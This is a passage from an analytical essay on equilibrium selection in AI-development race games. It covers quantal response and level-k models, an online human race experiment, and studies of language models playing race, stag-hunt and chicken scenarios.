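At p = 0.6, equilibria outside the principal branch appear only when λ is above about 0.306. When they first appear, companies play Safe 89 per cent of the time in them, while companies on the principal branch race 99.9 per cent of the time. At λ = 0.5 there are three equilibria, in which companies play Safe almost never, 74 per cent of the time or 99.4 per cent of the time. These approach the three Nash equilibria as errors vanish.

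McKelvey and Palfrey showed that logit equilibrium selects one Nash equilibrium in almost every game as errors shrink to zero. Turocy (2005), in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, found that in two-by-two games the principal branch ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the race game, the branch starts with companies playing Safe half the time and never returns to that level. If it did, each company would face a rival that plays Safe half the time. The two options have different expected payoffs against such a rival (except at p = 0.660), so a company that responds to payoffs at all would not choose them equally often. At p = 0.6 the branch therefore stays below one half. The joint-safety equilibrium and the mixed equilibrium both lie above one half, so the branch ends at the joint race. Above p = 0.660 the same argument leads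 to the joint-safety equilibrium.

The result doesn't depend on the logit formula. In *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, Friedman and Mauersberger (2022) allow any pattern of errors that meets some basic conditions and treats all players alike and all actions alike. They obtain the same kind of selection in coordination games under certain conditions on the payoffs.

When companies are unequal, the principal branch may not lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the earlier example, where one company faces a setback risk of 60 per cent and its rival 80 per cent, joint safety is risk-dominant and the principal branch leads to it. Dividing all the rival's payoffs by ten, as if it were a much smaller firm, leaves joint safety risk-dominant, because both products of deviation losses shrink by the same factor. But if both companies have the same λ, the smaller firm now errs far more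 often because it loses less from each error. The larger company can't count on it to be careful, so it begins to race, and the branch ends in a joint race.

A modeller may make this selection without noticing. The tool for quantal response equilibria in the game-theory software Gambit computes the principal branch, so anyone who takes its output as the forecast has chosen to start from random play.

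A different starting point can lead to a different equilibrium. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) models games in which some options stand out and players choose them more often than the payoffs alone would imply. Suppose Safe stands out in the race at p = 0.6, perhaps because every company has published a safety policy, and this doubles the odds of choosing it. At λ = 0.05, racing falls from 62 to 34 per cent. If the odds are multiplied by more than 2.1, companies that ignore payoffs already choose Safe with a probability above the switching belief of 0.678, and the branch ends in joint safety.

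### Can any behaviour contradict the theory?

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) objected in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the theory's good fit to experiments may mean little. Quantal response can be read as a best reply to payoffs that a player misjudges by random amounts. The logit formula assumes that the errors for different options are independent and follow the same distribution. They proved that a modeller who drops either assumption can fit any mixture of choices in any finite game by choosing a suitable mean-zero distribution of errors.

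Suppose companies race 80 per cent of the time at p = 0.9. Safe's payoff is then 8.2 higher than racing's, so most companies are choosing the worse option. This could happen if they always judged Safe's payoff correctly but overestimated racing's by 10 in four cases out of five and underestimated it by 40 in the fifth. Their average error would be zero, and racing would look better exactly 80 per cent of the time. A quantal response model with these errors would fit the behaviour perfectly without explaining it.

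In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) agreed that the theory needs restrictions and proposed four. Every option must have some chance of being chosen, choice probabilities must change smoothly with payoffs, raising an option's payoff must make players more likely to choose it, and players must choose better options more often than worse ones. The last condition rules out the example. In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (2018), they called the objection irrelevant in practice because virtually all applications assume independent errors with the same distribution.

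That answer is convincing for games with many options, but less so for this race. At p = 0.6, the four conditions exclude only average behaviour in which companies play Safe between 50 and 67.8 per cent of the time. In that range, companies would mostly choose Safe although racing paid more. For any other mixture, some λ makes the logit formula fit exactly. Haile and colleagues make the same point about symmetric two-by-two games in general. Finding that 62 per cent of companies race at p = 0.6 would therefore be almost no evidence for the theory.

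A proper test uses the λ estimated at one level of risk to predict behaviour at another. If 62 per cent race at p = 0.6, about 11 per cent should race at p = 0.9. Fernández Domingos and Han's volunteers chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both levels, but they could switch every round, so this isn't a direct test. Such tests have had mixed results. Haile and colleagues report that one error distribution explained how behaviour changed with the payoffs in a traveller's dilemma experiment, while other researchers rejected a constant distribution or found that it predicted poorly across games. Haile and colleagues also say that researchers typically estimate a new λ for each version of a game, whereas Goeree and colleagues, in their 2018 primer, describe using the same model for all versions as the norm.

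The precision also depends on the units of the payoffs. The race experiment paid £0.02 per point, so a λ of 0.05 per point is 2.5 per pound. In a race worth billions of pounds, that precision would imply practically no errors. One therefore can't simply apply a λ estimated from students or online volunteers to AI companies. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) fits λ to language models' choices but doesn't compare the values with human ones, partly because the payoffs in its formula differ from those of the game the models played.

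### A hierarchy of reasoners

Level-k models start from a level-0 player, who does not think strategically. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on. Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments made the idea popular. Her subjects guessed a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average won. In equilibrium everybody guesses 0, but many first guesses were near 33, the best reply to an average of 50, or near 22, the best reply to 33.

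Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed a variant of level-k reasoning in 2004, the cognitive hierarchy model. Its players think their rivals are spread across all the levels below their own, rather than all one level down. Camerer and his colleagues found that an average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning fitted many games.

Modellers commonly assume that level-0 companies choose at random. In the race at p = 0.6, a level-1 company therefore expects its rival to be equally likely to play Safe or Unsafe, so it races, as do all companies at higher levels. Risk dominance uses the same calculation, but here the 50/50 belief is about an imaginary rival that chooses at random. If companies average 1.5 steps of reasoning, 22 per cent are at level 0 and half of these play Safe by chance, so 89 per cent of all companies race. At p = 0.7, 89 per cent play Safe. The switch from mostly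 racing to mostly playing Safe happens entirely at p = 0.660, whereas quantal response at λ = 0.05 spreads it across the full range of risk.

If level 0 plays Safe instead, every level plays Safe throughout the coexistence range. More generally, all higher levels play Safe if level 0 does so with a probability above the switching belief, and otherwise they all race. The expected equilibrium therefore depends on what a developer would do if it gave no thought to its rivals. It might release each system as soon as it worked, which is Unsafe, or it might follow its published safety policy. Two modellers who agree on every payoff can make opposite forecasts if they assume different level-0 behaviour, and adding more levels of reasoning does not resolve the disagreement.

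Outside the coexistence range, the level-0 assumption hardly matters. For example, at p = 0.4 a level-1 company races even against a rival that is certain to play Safe.

### Why levels alternate in chicken

In the chicken matrix, Safe yields an average payoff of 4 against a level-0 rival that chooses at random, and racing yields 3.5, so a level-1 company plays Safe. A level-2 company expects its rival to play Safe, so it races. A level-3 company expects its rival to race, so it plays Safe, and the choices keep alternating at higher levels. When two level-2 companies meet, both race because each is certain that the other will play Safe. They are overconfident, since neither considers that its rival may have reasoned just as far.

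The cognitive hierarchy model weakens this pattern. With an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning, a level-2 company thinks that 40 per cent of its rivals are at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1. It races because it expects 20 per cent of them to race, below the one-third that would deter it. A level-3 company also accounts for level-2 companies, which race, so it expects 45 per cent of rivals to race and plays Safe, as do all higher levels. Overall, 36 per cent of companies race, and both companies race in 13 per cent of encounters. The mixed equilibrium gives almost the same figures, 33 and 11 per cent, although no company above level 0 randomises in the cognitive hierarchy model.

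Quantal response predicts more collisions. At λ = 1, each company in the symmetric equilibrium races 43 per cent of the time, and both race 18 per cent of the time. Experience may do little to reduce these collisions. In *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023), players' choices become more accurate only up to the point where greater accuracy would make behaviour unstable. If companies in this game respond to how often their rivals raced last time, they overcorrect once λ exceeds about 1.4. At that precision they still race 42 per cent of the time, and more accurate replies would make the rate of racing swing up and down instead of settling at one-third.

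### People and organisations

Level-k models would be more useful for prediction if a person's level were a stable trait. In 2015, Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber tested this by having the same subjects play two families of games. Subjects' levels were fairly consistent within one family but not within the other, and there was no correlation between their levels in the two families. Even if someone could measure how many steps ahead an AI executive thinks in negotiations over chips, the measurement might be little help in predicting the same person's reasoning in a safety race.

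Companies also make decisions through boards, committees and staff, who may catch errors that one person would miss. In a 2005 experiment with Nagel's guessing game, Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter found that groups of three didn't reason further than individuals at first, but learned faster. Faster learning matters less if developers face the decisive stage of a race only once.

More reliable decisions can make a race safer or more dangerous. Suppose each company decides by a majority vote of three directors, who err independently with λ = 0.05 and correctly predict how often the rival's board will choose Safe. At p = 0.9, voting reduces racing from 11 to 2 per cent. At p = 0.6, it increases racing from 62 to 73 per cent, because the vote filters out many of the errors that led companies to choose Safe. But if all three directors rely on the same briefing about the rival, their errors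 won't be independent, and the vote will filter out fewer of them.

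## What people and language models do in race experiments

The payoffs of the two-strategy race game come from an experiment, so one can compare each rule's predictions with what people did. None of the rules predicts their behaviour well. When Fernández Domingos and Han raised the maximum setback risk from 60 to 90 per cent, their volunteers played Unsafe just as often as before.

### A race between volunteers

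Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and 340 of them completed the experiment. Each played the role of a company seeking "technological supremacy" in one race against a stranger. In every round both players chose at the same time and then saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The maximum setback risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

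Before collecting data, the two researchers registered the hypothesis that people would play Safe more often at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent. The table compares the predictions for the two-strategy game with the volunteers' choices from the second round onwards.

| Share of Unsafe choices | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk dominance | 100% | 100% | 0% |
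| Mixed equilibrium | None exists | 32% | 97% |
| Volunteers | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |

Payoff dominance predicts no racing at either of the higher risks, which is too low. Risk dominance predicts a complete switch between those two risks, but there was none. The standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points, so even a switch by one player in ten would probably have been detectable. The mixed equilibrium does no better, since it predicts far more racing when racing is more dangerous.

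The 10 per cent treatment suggests that equilibrium selection is only part of the problem. At that risk, always racing is the only equilibrium of the two-strategy game, yet the volunteers chose Safe more than a third of the time.

Most players must have used both Safe and Unsafe within a single race, because the reported effect sizes imply that individual rates of Unsafe play had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. If half the pairs had settled on Safe and half on Unsafe, every pair would have been in equilibrium and the average would still have been near one half, but the standard deviation would have been about 50 points. Players in the same pair did tend to race about equally often, especially at higher risk. That fits a stag hunt, in which a rival's caution matters more as the setback risk grows.

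The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. If the rival had just played Unsafe, the player's odds of playing Unsafe more than doubled, for example from a probability of 50 per cent to about 70. In a regression that gives each pair its own baseline, a comparable estimate is less than half as large and not quite statistically significant.

The evidence that falling behind makes players choose Unsafe is weaker, although the paper's title emphasises it. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. After a player's own Unsafe move, a lead slightly increased the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again. The effect of position is also hard to separate from that of habit, because players who often choose Unsafe tend to get ahead. All of these results are exploratory. Neither registered hypothesis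 was supported. One was that people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would predict how they played.

### Four strategies instead of two

The volunteers could change course in every round, so always-Safe and always-Unsafe may be the wrong strategies to compare. The four-strategy version adds two strategies that copy the rival's last move. It predicts Unsafe play from the first round at 10 and 60 per cent, and conditional safety at 90 per cent, where both players start Safe and copy each other.

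Racing collapses when the risk of a setback is 90 per cent because losing the race then has a higher expected payoff than winning it. Against a rival that always races, a conditionally safe company plays Safe once and then races half a step behind. It never wins the prize, so it never risks a setback. In a nine-round race it keeps 0.6 from the first round and 2 from each of the others, or 16.6 in all, whereas racing from the start has an expected payoff of 6.8. When the risk is 60 per cent, racing from the start has an expected payoff of 27.2, so falling behind on purpose is worse.

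The payoffs at other risk levels make falling behind the better reply above p = 0.756. Conditional safety is an equilibrium from about p = 0.652 upwards, because below that a company does better to open with Unsafe and then copy. Safe and racing equilibria therefore still coexist in the four-strategy game, but only between 0.652 and 0.756, and none of the three treatments lies in that range. On this analysis, the experiment could not test how people choose between the two equilibria. It tested whether they would race at 60 per cent risk and play Safe at 90 per cent, and they did neither consistently.

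The four strategies also leave out one that does better against a conditionally safe rival. Suppose a company facing such a rival at 90 per cent plays Safe for four rounds, Unsafe in the fifth, and Safe from then on. The race cannot end before the fifth round. If it ends there, the company takes the whole prize with a setback risk of only 18 per cent, and if it continues, the rival draws level in the next round. The expected payoff is 61.3, against 59 for staying Safe, so conditional safety is not an equilibrium of the race that the volunteers played. Each addition to the list of strategies has changed the prediction, although the payoffs stayed the same.

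### A good fit from weak imitation

With strong imitation, the evolutionary model of Fernández Domingos and Han follows the four-strategy equilibria. *Humans Are More Diverse* reconstructs the model and gives its predicted rates of Unsafe play as 99.2, 98.0 and 1.9 per cent for the three risk levels. The version that fits the volunteers best has frequent random changes of strategy and weak imitation (β = 0.01). At that strength, a player has a 55 per cent probability of copying someone seen to earn 20 points more, compared with 50 per cent if payoffs had no influence.

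A population like this stays close to random play. If everybody picked one of the four strategies at random, half of all choices would be Unsafe, because every strategy has a mirror image that swaps Safe and Unsafe. The volunteers' rates were only 6 to 14 percentage points above one half, so a slight push towards Unsafe is enough for the model to match them. Many other noisy models would probably fit as well, including some that lead to a different equilibrium once the noise disappears. The fit is therefore little evidence for the model's way of selecting equilibria. It also doesn't show that individuals chose at random, since they responded to their rivals.

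### Limits of the experiment

The stakes were small. At a risk of 60 per cent, a player who raced against an always-Safe rival gave up 10.36 points on average, or about 21p, and everyone who finished received £2 regardless. Each volunteer also played only one race. In the stag-hunt experiments of Dal Bó and colleagues, risk dominance described people's choices much better after 15 rounds than in the first round, so one would expect it to describe choices poorly here.

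Results from the 10 per cent risk treatment need particular caution because Fernández Domingos and Han added it, and recruited its players, after seeing that behaviour at the higher risks did not match their original model. South Africans made up 69 per cent of these players, compared with 23 per cent of players at 60 per cent risk and 43 per cent at 90 per cent risk. The difference between the 10 per cent treatment and the higher risks is no longer statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics. It is therefore unclear whether the volunteers responded to the level of risk at all.

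The setback in this race harms only the company that took the risk. People might play differently if an accident also hurt the rival or the public, but the experiment did not test this.

A direct test of the selection rules would have players commit to Safe or Unsafe for a whole race and then play again with new partners. Risks of 60 and 75 per cent would work well because both lie within the coexistence range of the two-strategy game, and risk dominance predicts a different choice at each risk while payoff dominance predicts the same choice at both.

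### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. The next table gives the rates by risk level for five of the models, with ten races in each cell.

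| Share of Unsafe choices | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

GPT-5-nano was as cautious at 10 per cent risk, where racing is the only equilibrium, as it was where there are two equilibria. Its caution is therefore not evidence that it had picked the safe one. The Gemini models raced less as the risk rose, but still chose Unsafe more than half the time at 90 per cent.

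Claude Opus 5 came closest to following one of the selection rules. After the first round, it played Unsafe on almost every decision at 10 per cent risk and on almost none at 90. It played Unsafe 33 per cent of the time overall, so it must have mostly played Safe at 60. Payoff dominance predicts this pattern, but simply avoiding large risks would produce the same choices. A model playing against its own copy may also have better grounds than a company for expecting its rival to reason as it does.

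The volunteers varied more than any of the models. *Humans Are More Diverse* sorts the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns and finds all eleven among the humans. For GPT-5-nano, 95 per cent of sequences fall into three patterns of mostly Safe moves. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as the volunteers, but it barely reacted to its rival's last move, which was the best predictor of human choices.

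Instructions also had a large effect on the models. The experimenters could add a sentence to the prompt describing the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very daring. Changing the description from very cautious to very daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, this effect was far larger than that of the setback risk, but for Claude Opus 5 the risk mattered at least as much. If companies let such systems make strategic decisions, whoever writes the instructions could change which equilibrium the companies reach without changing the payoffs.

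It is also doubtful that the models understood the game well. The paper tested this on a small model outside the group of seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. A player that makes so many errors can't be choosing an equilibrium by comparing payoffs, even if its moves look sensible. The larger models may well do better, but we can't tell from their moves alone.

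Two of the models also raced in groups of three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Risk dominance and global games both predict that racing becomes more attractive as the number of companies grows, but neither model's rate rose steadily. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races and the payoffs per round changed with the number of companies.

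In these groups, GPT-5-nano raced more often when it was last (33 per cent of the time) than when it was ahead or tied for the lead (20 per cent). This pattern reversed when the prompt described a daring executive, probably because the copies that raced most were then in front.

### Stag hunts and chicken as stories

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 short stories about AI risks, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 317 stag hunts and 379 games of chicken. Each story describes what two sides stand to gain or lose, usually without numbers. Each model recommended an action to both sides, one at a time. The table shows how often its advice led to the highest total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts, that means joint cooperation. In chicken it usually does too, although the score sometimes also counts an outcome in which only one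 side gives way.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

A player who always chose an equilibrium, and picked the payoff-dominant one when there were two, would never cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and always cooperate in the stag hunt. Gemini 3 Flash came fairly close to that. Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 cooperated less in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma, which no selection rule can explain, because cooperation is an equilibrium only in the stag hunt. The average of 57 per cent covers stag hunts with different payoffs, so we can't tell from it whether the models follow risk dominance.

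The wording matters a great deal here too, and models can cooperate or defect in the same game depending on how much of it the experimenter writes as a story. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to the stories, the rate at which the models chose the cooperative outcome fell by about 11 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. When they removed the story and left only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, the models played the equilibrium, which is to defect, 91 per cent of the time.

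Cobben and colleagues also tested rule changes on six of the models. In chicken, letting the players exchange messages raised the share of joint collisions from 6 to 26 per cent, and contracts raised it to 38 per cent. Models that learned the other side would give way often pressed ahead, which is the best reply in chicken, though in a stag hunt the same information would be a reason to hold back.

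A trusted mediator who gave each side private advice helped most. Across all the games, the share of choices that led to the best total outcome rose from 62 to 93 per cent. Prisoner's dilemmas make up about a third of the stories, so cooperation in them must have reached at least three-quarters. Correlated equilibrium cannot explain this, because in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma a player always gains by ignoring advice to cooperate. The models seem to have followed the advice simply because they were given it. The people in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment were more reluctant to follow recommendations that they could gain by ignoring.

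These were one-shot choices, and the models were advising someone else instead of acting for themselves. Pairing different models lowered the average score by 6 points. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Other simulations and war games

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that language models tend to cooperate instead of playing a Nash equilibrium when the prompt describes several rounds and a game in which both sides can gain. If the prompt tells them to play the best response to a given payoff function, most do. The models' play can therefore match a solution concept because the prompt told them to follow it.

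*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) places leading language models in simulated nuclear crises between fictional states. It finds that behavior differs systematically between models and depends on how the scenario is framed. Such a simulation can suggest which kinds of threat a model treats as credible. Testing a selection rule would also require varying the payoffs while keeping the story and the model fixed.

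People have played out AI races in much richer settings. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) studies Intelligence Rising, an exercise in which participants explore possible AI futures. The study's 2024 preprint draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. They describe races as destabilising and international cooperation as crucial for avoiding catastrophe. The exercise can include things a two-by-two game leaves out, such as conflicts between a company's interests and its government's. But the evidence is facilitators' observations, not a controlled comparison, so we can't tell whether the groups that raced had a safe equilibrium available.
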